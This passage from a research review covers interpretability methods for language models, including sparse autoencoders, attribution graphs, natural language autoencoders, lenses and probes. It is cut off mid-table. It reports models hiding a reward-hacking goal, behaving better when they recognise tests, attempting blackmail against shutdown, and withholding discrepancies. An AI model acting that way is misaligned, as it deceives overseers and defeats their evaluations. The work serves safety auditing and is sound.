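In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each applied sparse autoencoders to a model it was selling. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, about five sixths of the way through the model. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They reported the loss recovered, 98.2%, only in a footnote.

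Each further reduction in a model's loss takes much more computing power than the last, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in computing power. The 10% therefore doesn't mean that the autoencoder missed 90% of what GPT-4 does. But the figure is for copies at a single layer, and tracing features through the model requires copies at several layers, where the errors can accumulate. Small rises in loss deserve similar caution in other work, including the 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues allowed when they pruned neurons.

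Larger autoencoders reproduced activations more accurately, but Gao and colleagues found that a curve levelling off above zero error fitted their results much better than one falling to zero. Their formula for GPT-4 implies that, with 128 features active per token, about 18% of the variance would remain unexplained however many features the autoencoder had. They suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise or some structure that a sparse sum of features can't capture. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

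A smaller remainder isn't always better, though. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could have one for every possible activation, so it would reproduce the activations perfectly without explaining anything.

Anthropic's three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported that each explained at least 65% of the variance at the model's middle layer, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a test on 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

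Templeton and colleagues also looked for gaps by checking for features that matched concepts Claude had certainly learned. They gave Claude a phrase naming a concept, had a model describe the five most active features, and asked a person whether any description was specific to that concept. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

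Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often the concept appeared in text. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found a similar frequency threshold in all four. By their estimate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion working features, about 80 times as many as their largest autoencoder had.

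A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. The test therefore shows that the list of features is incomplete, but it doesn't measure how much of Claude's knowledge the copies have lost.

### When 99.96% leaves out a third

Variance explained can mislead as badly as loss recovered. In many language models, a few residual stream values become enormous at certain tokens, often the first one in the text. These massive activations depend little on the text's content. They cause later heads to attend to those tokens, and in many models they concentrate nearly all the variance in a single direction.

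Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out what this does to the score. Let $w$ be the share of variance on the dominant direction. If the autoencoder copies that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{share unexplained elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{share unexplained overall}}{1 - w}$$

Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, that second figure ranged from 12% to 33%. The overall figure can hide such a gap because the dominant direction holds almost all the variance. If it held 999 of 1,000 units, an autoencoder that copied those 999 and missed a third of the last unit would explain 99.97% of the total while missing a third of everything that varies with the content of the text. Their autoencoders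 were fairly small and learned from only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia, so larger ones might do better.

They also checked autoencoders released by other groups. The table shows how many times larger the unexplained share becomes when they leave out the dominant direction.

| Released autoencoders | Typical increase |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's for GPT-2 | 1.02 to 1.05 times |
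| Pythia | 1.5 times |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 times |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 99 times |
| Qwen Scope, without the most extreme tokens | about 1.03 times |

The problem is therefore serious for some autoencoders and negligible for others. Qwen Scope's training excluded extreme tokens, so the lower figure is probably the fairer one for it.

Massive activations also distort judgements about which features matter. When Delisle and Tan ranked the features of a GPT-2 autoencoder by how much damage removing each one did, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run. Most of these features were pieces of the dominant direction, which each run had divided up differently. Removing that direction before training made the top features far more consistent across runs. It also reduced the error elsewhere by 34% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models.

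Other recent figures are in a similar range. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports both common scores for the same autoencoders: 77.6% of the variance explained and 98.3% of the loss recovered in Llama-3.1-8B, and 86.8% and 99.1% in Qwen2.5-7B. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), a Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder left 12% of the variance unexplained in Gemma-3-1B, and one from the research group EleutherAI left 35% unexplained at an MLP layer in Llama-3.2-1B. The 12% may be too low, because the calculation includes any dominant direction. These recent figures all come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, whereas the figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet date from 2024.

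Variance explained, like the interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues studied, can fail to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that autoencoders explained about the same share of the variance in a small Pythia model as in an untrained copy of it. A smaller unexplained remainder doesn't guarantee better predictions either. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders at the same place in Gemma-3 1B on copying, grammar and IOI. The researchers used the separate effects of features to predict the effect of changing several at once. The size of the remainder was almost unrelated to how often they predicted the wrong direction of change, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01.

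### What the error consists of

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom, 2024) lists possible reasons for the error in autoencoders' reconstructions. Researchers might be bad at training autoencoders, or might be allowing too few active features per token. The activations might also contain a dense signal that autoencoders systematically miss, or the assumptions behind the method might be wrong. Better training could fix the first problem, but it would not correct wrong assumptions.

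Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to narrow this down by studying the error directly. They used public autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and asked how well a linear function of the original activation could predict the error:

1. Subtract the autoencoder's copy from the original activation. The result is the error.
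2. Fit a linear function that predicts the error from the original activation, using 150,000 tokens.
3. Test it on another 97,000 tokens. Call the part it predicts the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error.

In step 3, the linear function typically predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72%. It could not have done this if the error were random noise unrelated to the activation. The error's size was even easier to predict, and large autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same tokens as small ones.

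A feature that the autoencoder has not yet learned should end up in the linear error, because its contribution to the activation is itself linear. The linear error shrank as the autoencoders grew, which fits this explanation. The nonlinear error stayed about the same at the middle layers across autoencoders of very different sizes, as long as the number of active features per token was constant, but it fell somewhat at other layers. A better procedure for choosing which features to activate reduced the total error a little but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

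Engels and colleagues concluded that larger autoencoders may never remove the nonlinear error. They also suspected that this error contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear error. To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each part of one existing autoencoder's error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences fit their suspicion but are too small to show that the two parts are fundamentally different.

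The autoencoder may introduce some of the error itself. If it wrongly activates a feature for cats, its copy of the model's activations contains a cat component that the original lacks, and the error contains that component with its sign reversed. This part of the error comes from the autoencoder's mistake rather than from a concept it missed. Engels and colleagues found that the copy alone could predict half of the nonlinear error in one autoencoder, although they warned that this partly follows from how nonlinear error is defined.

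### Could a dangerous behaviour sit in the remainder?

Missing a feature that matters on one token in a billion adds almost nothing to an autoencoder's average error, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn it. The tests on Claude 3 Sonnet are consistent with this.

Chris Olah set out the worry in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anthropic had found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. He estimated that there must be at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found, and probably more. Most features might therefore be too rare for current methods to find, and Olah called these the dark matter of neural networks. (Engels and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for all of the variance that an autoencoder leaves unexplained.)

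He added that rare features matter less because they are uncommon. That is true for predicting ordinary text, but safety researchers worry about a model that behaves well almost all the time and does something harmful under unusual conditions. An autoencoder's failure to capture such behaviour would barely affect any of the scores. If the behaviour occurred on one token in a million, and the autoencoder's copy raised the loss on those tokens by 10, the average loss would rise by 0.00001. Loss recovered, which was 95% in the earlier example, would fall by about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

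A score of 99.9% can't rule out a dangerous behaviour that the method missed, but a large unexplained remainder isn't evidence of one either. An autoencoder that explains 65% of the variance could include the relevant feature even if one that explains 95% lacks it.

### Noise or complex behaviour?

The argument is much stronger if the remainder is mainly complex behaviour than if it is mostly noise. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports the clearest experiment on this, which examined how Gemma-2 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the verb has to agree with "girls" and not with the nearer "assistants". The researchers studied a circuit made of autoencoder features plus the error at each layer. When they replaced the residual stream's errors with their averages, the circuit stopped working.

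Removing the errors gives later layers activations unlike any they received in training, which alone may explain this result. But when the researchers patched in the errors from the matching sentence with the other grammatical number, the score of the other verb form rose. The errors therefore seem to carry information about the particular sentence. In a discussion under the post, a reader and one of the researchers agreed that this weakens the first explanation, though both effects could be present. Nobody had yet repeated the experiment with the linear and nonlinear errors separated, which might distinguish the two effects.

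This is evidence that the unexplained remainder is not pure noise. It can matter even for simple behaviour such as subject-verb agreement. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that the remainder can also contain information relevant to whether a model refuses a request, so it can matter for safety too.

The evidence that the remainder is concentrated in complex behaviour is weaker. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that sparse autoencoders' preference for few active features suppresses the many-dimensional variation within reasoning. The researchers who studied grammar also wrote that "error nodes", which stand for the remainder in diagrams of a model's computation, have more influence when prompts are complex, rare or unusual. Neither is a measurement of how the remainder is distributed across kinds of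 behaviour.

When Engels and colleagues restored either part of the error to the model, however, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also recount a dispute over whether autoencoder errors are unusually harmful. An earlier experiment had found that the autoencoders' copies of activations damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size did. The difference disappeared when other researchers made the changes more realistic by moving one real activation towards another.

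The remainder therefore looks like a mixture of missing features, structure that autoencoders can't represent well, and the autoencoders' own mistakes. Researchers can recover some of it if they know what they are looking for. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on text from a single field explained about 15–20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope ones. A safety team could do the same with examples of deception or sabotage, but this would help much less with behaviour that nobody has yet seen the model produce.

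## What has interpretability inside frontier models found?

AI companies can look inside their own largest models, so their work is the most direct test of the complaint that the field studies small models and easy tasks. A strong answer to that complaint would use a frontier model, concern a behaviour that could do harm, and explain how the model produces that behaviour as well as detecting it. Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published work that meets one or two of these conditions, and in one case comes close to all three.

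### Tracing a rhyme

Sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 gave researchers long lists of features, but no account of how the features affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs to supply one. They build a graph as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
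2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is a replacement model, made of features instead of neurons.
3. For the prompt under study, hold the attention weights fixed at their values in the original model. At each layer, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections are the error nodes.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the next token.
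5. Remove the features and connections that matter least, and group similar features by hand.

If $y^\ell$ is the real output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $a^k$ the strength of the transcoder's features at layer $k$, then

$$y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^k + e^\ell$$

where each $W$ converts features into MLP output and $e^\ell$ is the error. The errors make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly on that prompt, however poor the transcoder is. Without them, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. Error nodes also have no inputs in the graph, so an analyst who follows a path back to one can't go any further. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained, and the result can still have hundreds of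 nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggested that the model, although it writes one token at a time, planned the rhyme before starting the second line rather than looking for one only at the last word. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then influenced both the last word and the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison.

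A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested this account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". Steering at any position other than the line break did not change the final word. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and 70% of the new lines ended in the injected word. This is good evidence that Haiku plans ahead, though only across one line of verse.

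Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Haiku had not planned the other half or the transcoder had missed the plan. Across all kinds of prompts, they estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough, and they were judging their own method on prompts they chose, but Barez and colleagues say papers often leave out this kind of count. Lindsey and colleagues described their published examples as successes and a biased sample, and said that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

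Some mechanisms found on simple tasks also operate in other contexts. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that looks up the last digit from the 6 and the 9. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1 instead. The lookup feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model could predict the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction became 1998.

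They also traced a more worrying behaviour in a version of Haiku that other Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model exploited supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and concealed this when asked. One feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text without the conversation format. When they suppressed such features, the chance that the model added an unrequested verse after a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. The same features contributed much less to its habit of adding chocolate to recipes, which mostly depended on other paths in the model.

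Because the method holds attention fixed, the graphs show what information the attention heads moved but not why they moved it. In one of the paper's examples, which asks for the opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to work by changing where the heads attend. A later extension of the method also covers attention.

### A model that recognised its tests

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests was 0%, down from earlier models, but it was also much better than they were at recognising tests. When interpretability researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

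Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, describes how the researchers reached this kind of result. They used "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave, to compare the model's features at different stages of training. One feature that became more active over training responded to fake or suspicious content. The researchers then suppressed this feature and had another AI model run a range of test scenarios.

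In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". The unmodified model left the data out. With the feature suppressed, the model used the data while writing that this violated the policy, so a failure to notice the rule does not explain the change in behavior.

The evidence doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Under every such intervention, it behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models, and usually better, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also pointed out. The features were also weak predictors of natural behaviour. When the researchers ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of 100 honeypots, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance among the runs in which it didn't mention being tested.

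Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand the mechanism. The model might be deliberately behaving well for an audience, or recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles. Both explanations fit the steering results, but they imply very different behaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test.

### Turning activations into sentences

A feature for "fake or suspicious content" is a short label for a complicated state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system that describes an activation in several sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The researchers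 train them in these steps:

1. Have another model read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. Train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
2. Insert a new activation into the verbaliser's prompt, in place of a token's vector, and let it write several descriptions.
3. Give each description, without the activation, to the reconstructor.
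4. Reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

The quantity they minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

where $V$ is the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor. After the first step, the system explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and by the end of training it explained 60–80%. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true or even readable. The researchers relied on the first step, and on a penalty for drifting away from normal text, to keep it in plain language.

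The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the word "vodka", the prompt's one obvious cue. This led them to suspect faulty training data, which they could check for without the tool. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

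The audit also looked for evaluation awareness that the model did not state. For each transcript, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The measure fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness.

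These results show that the measure responds to awareness, as intended, but its absolute level means little. Each transcript has 50 descriptions, so a false alarm in one description out of a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It also misses cases, since in a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, it detected less awareness than the model stated openly.

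The descriptions can also include invented claims. Given a text about Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such false claims, which further training did not reduce. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text, but they had no equivalent way to check a claim that the model suspects a trick, which is the kind of claim an auditor cares about. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer that suspicion from the topic even if the activation doesn't contain it.

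A test with the hidden-goal version of Haiku gives stronger evidence that the descriptions are useful. AI agents with an NLA could find that the model was exploiting flaws in reward models, even without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the researchers had trained the NLA at a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found the relevant feature. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

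### Words the model is ready to use

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read the output of single neurons, but it can also list the words that a whole activation prepares the model to use. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues argued that these words reveal something like a "global workspace". The term comes from a neuroscience theory that people can report and reason with information once it enters a shared space that many brain processes can access.

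The main experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, swap one concept for another. Let the columns of $V$ be the lens vectors for two words. The researchers measure how much of each is in the activation $h$, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest alone:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the two amounts in $c$. Suppose, for simplicity, that "spider" is the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 7). Then $c$ is (5, 1), swapping its entries gives (1, 5), and the new activation is (1, 5, 7).

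When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without writing "spider". Replacing its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unwritten step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A small part of each activation was responsible for these effects. The researchers split the model's representations of concepts into a part made of a few lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The share of variance a part explains is therefore a poor guide to its importance here, as it was for massive activations.

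The lens doesn't capture everything the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a Spanish passage and asked it to name a famous author who wrote in that language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at the words of the question, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They call such processing automatic and warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the workspace.

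The researchers then applied the lens to the blackmail test, in which the model acts as a company's assistant and reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for about 30 words and word fragments like "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, or 7%. This supports the earlier audit of the same model with a different tool. The model still refused in the great majority of runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong.

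A word in the lens does not prove that a model has a matching intention. When a model trained to cheat on coding tasks was asked for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared near the top of the lens, while a normal model had "code" and "request". Similar words had already appeared in an earlier version of the model, which had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet gone through the training in which it learned to cheat. An auditor who saw only the lens might have wrongly concluded that the earlier version had learned to cheat.

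### Personas and probes

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, studies a different danger, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers produced this effect in GPT-4o and used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after the training. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", had become more active. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding the feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained model's activations reduced them. These experiments go further than detecting the feature and suggest why narrow training has broad effects, but they don't trace how the feature leads to a particular answer.

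Probes are the interpretability method that Google DeepMind has used in a public product. They now check users' requests to Gemini for attempted cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind them. The probes use activations that Gemini has to compute anyway, so running them takes very little extra compute.

The main difficulty was length. Suppose a probe gives each token a score, with positive scores meaning harmful. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, ten harmful ones score 8 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, so the probe passes the prompt as harmless. The researchers' MultiMax probe takes the highest score instead of an average:

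$$f = \sum_{k} \max_j \; v_k^\top y_j$$

where $y_j$ is the processed activation at token $j$ and each $v_k$ is a learned direction. Another version takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system that passed the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error rate than either method alone, though with wide error bars. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. The probes are also narrower in scope than the audits, because they detect what a user is asking for and not what the model intends.

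### Mechanisms and states

| Work | Was the model at the frontier? | Could the behaviour do harm? | What did the researchers establish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | Close, but a lightweight model | Mostly not, and the hidden goal was deliberate | Parts of a mechanism, on selected prompts |
| Sonnet 4.5 audit | Yes | Yes | A state that influences behaviour |
| Persona features | Close | Yes, but researchers induced it | A state that influences behaviour |
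| NLAs | Yes | Yes | Mostly states, and one cause in the training data |
| J-lens | Yes, though months after release | Yes, in the audits | Steps in simple reasoning, and states in the audits |
| Production probes | In use on Gemini, but tested on a lighter model | Yes | A state only |

The complaint about model size still holds, in a weaker form, for explanations of mechanisms, but no longer for methods that detect or change a state. Researchers have traced the most steps for rhymes, addition and questions about spiders. Like the older circuit tasks, these have a short answer and a hidden step that a person can guess. For evaluation awareness, researchers can show that a state exists and that removing it changes the model's behavior, but they can't yet say which cues in a prompt produce the state or how it leads the model to refuse.

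One case from the Opus 4.6 audit comes close to meeting all three conditions. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. They could explain part of the mechanism behind this risk-relevant behaviour in a frontier model because the task was arithmetic with a single number as its answer.

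### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5, because customers get the model's text but not its activations. The same Anthropic researchers built the tools, chose the cases and judged the results, usually with the help of other Claude models. They disclose many of the limits, but readers have to trust them about what they left out.

Outsiders can test the methods on open-weight models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several finished NLAs, which anyone can try on Neuronpedia (2026). Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the variance explained from 38% to 71%, which is within the range for Claude. Another researcher, Chalnev, had independently developed a very similar method. Anthropic also published invited commentaries on the workspace paper by researchers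 including Dehaene, Naccache and Neel Nanda. Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

Open release also makes faults easier to find and fix. The original J-lens weights every position in its sample texts equally, though some add a lot of noise. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It includes an improvement from another variant, the R-lens, and comes with code and a demonstration on an open 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

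Such work can show that a method is sound and that a phenomenon isn't limited to Claude, but it can't confirm a specific claim about a closed model, such as the rise from 0 to 13 attempts at blackmail.

Outsiders can sometimes check the behaviour that a claim is meant to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in its standing instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference between the two versions to make a steering vector, which made odd answers much more common. But they reported that the original behaviour is fragile and doesn't seem to occur in the public version of the model that outside developers use.

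## Does this research beat simpler methods on safety tasks?

An interpretability tool can be right about a model and still be unnecessary, if reading the model's answers or training a simple classifier would have led to the same conclusion. To test whether a tool adds anything, researchers need a task that is useful in itself and a serious attempt to do it without the tool. Several groups have made such comparisons since 2025. Some worked on targets specified in advance, such as harmful requests, and others had auditors search for behaviour they had not been told about.

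### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported on whether the method was useful. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with a goal as ambitious as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible.

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. They compared a baseline linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with a method limited to one or a few autoencoder features. They expected the second method to work better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe uses thousands of numbers and can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, while using a few features with clear meanings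 should make this less likely.

Both kinds of probe learned from 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful because they quoted a harmful request but asked the model only to count its words. The researchers then used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions. Their measure was

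$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}),$$

the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score $s$ than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

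Part of the reason is that the autoencoder's copy of the activations leaves out some information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on this copy, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the copy lacked information the probe needed. In an artificial setting where Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features, autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. But Smith and colleagues also thought that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle.

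The test left little room for improvement, since no method can score much higher than 0.999. The result counts against the extra step of breaking activations into features before using them, but not against looking inside models, because the linear probe reads activations too.

The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their original training sets, a benefit the scores don't reflect. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two sets, because the harmless set included questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

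### Trying harder with the baseline

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that a linear probe can expose such problems too, if someone reads the ordinary texts that activate it most. The researchers compared probes on a wide variety of datasets, including difficult conditions where they expected autoencoders to have an advantage: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and unfamiliar data.

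Autoencoder probes beat ordinary methods on some individual datasets. Practitioners can use different methods for different datasets, so the researchers also tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods improved results. They could not find a way of combining the two that consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone.

In one dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature predicted grammaticality about as well as the dataset's own labels, which revealed how many of the labels were wrong. But simple methods could also detect poor data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that the gains disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted autoencoders to win, so hostility to the method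 is unlikely to explain their findings.

Steering gave a similar result. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Potts, Geiger and others, tests methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model towards them. It found that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", and for steering, one of those baselines was to ask for the concept in the prompt. Smith and colleagues became less hopeful about autoencoders because of this, several parallel negative results, and their own.

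Neurons did somewhat better in the second part of Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 study. They picked neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything or using labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering directions, they worked about as well as trained ones. Neurons are therefore a convenient substitute when no labelled examples are available, but a safety team that can collect them would usually do better to train a classifier for detection.

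### Looking for a hidden objective

An auditor may not know what to collect examples of. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask other people or AI agents to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with four teams who didn't know the model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the same goal that Lindsey and colleagues traced in a version of Haiku.

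Three teams found the objective, using autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. All three had the model's weights and training data, and the fourth team had neither, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped compared with reading its training data. Searching the training data by meaning, which involves no interpretability, was also a good baseline.

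Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and planted 14 behaviours across them, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method.

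An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. At the end it made ten guesses, and only one had to be right.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Simple prompting tools, such as writing the start of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
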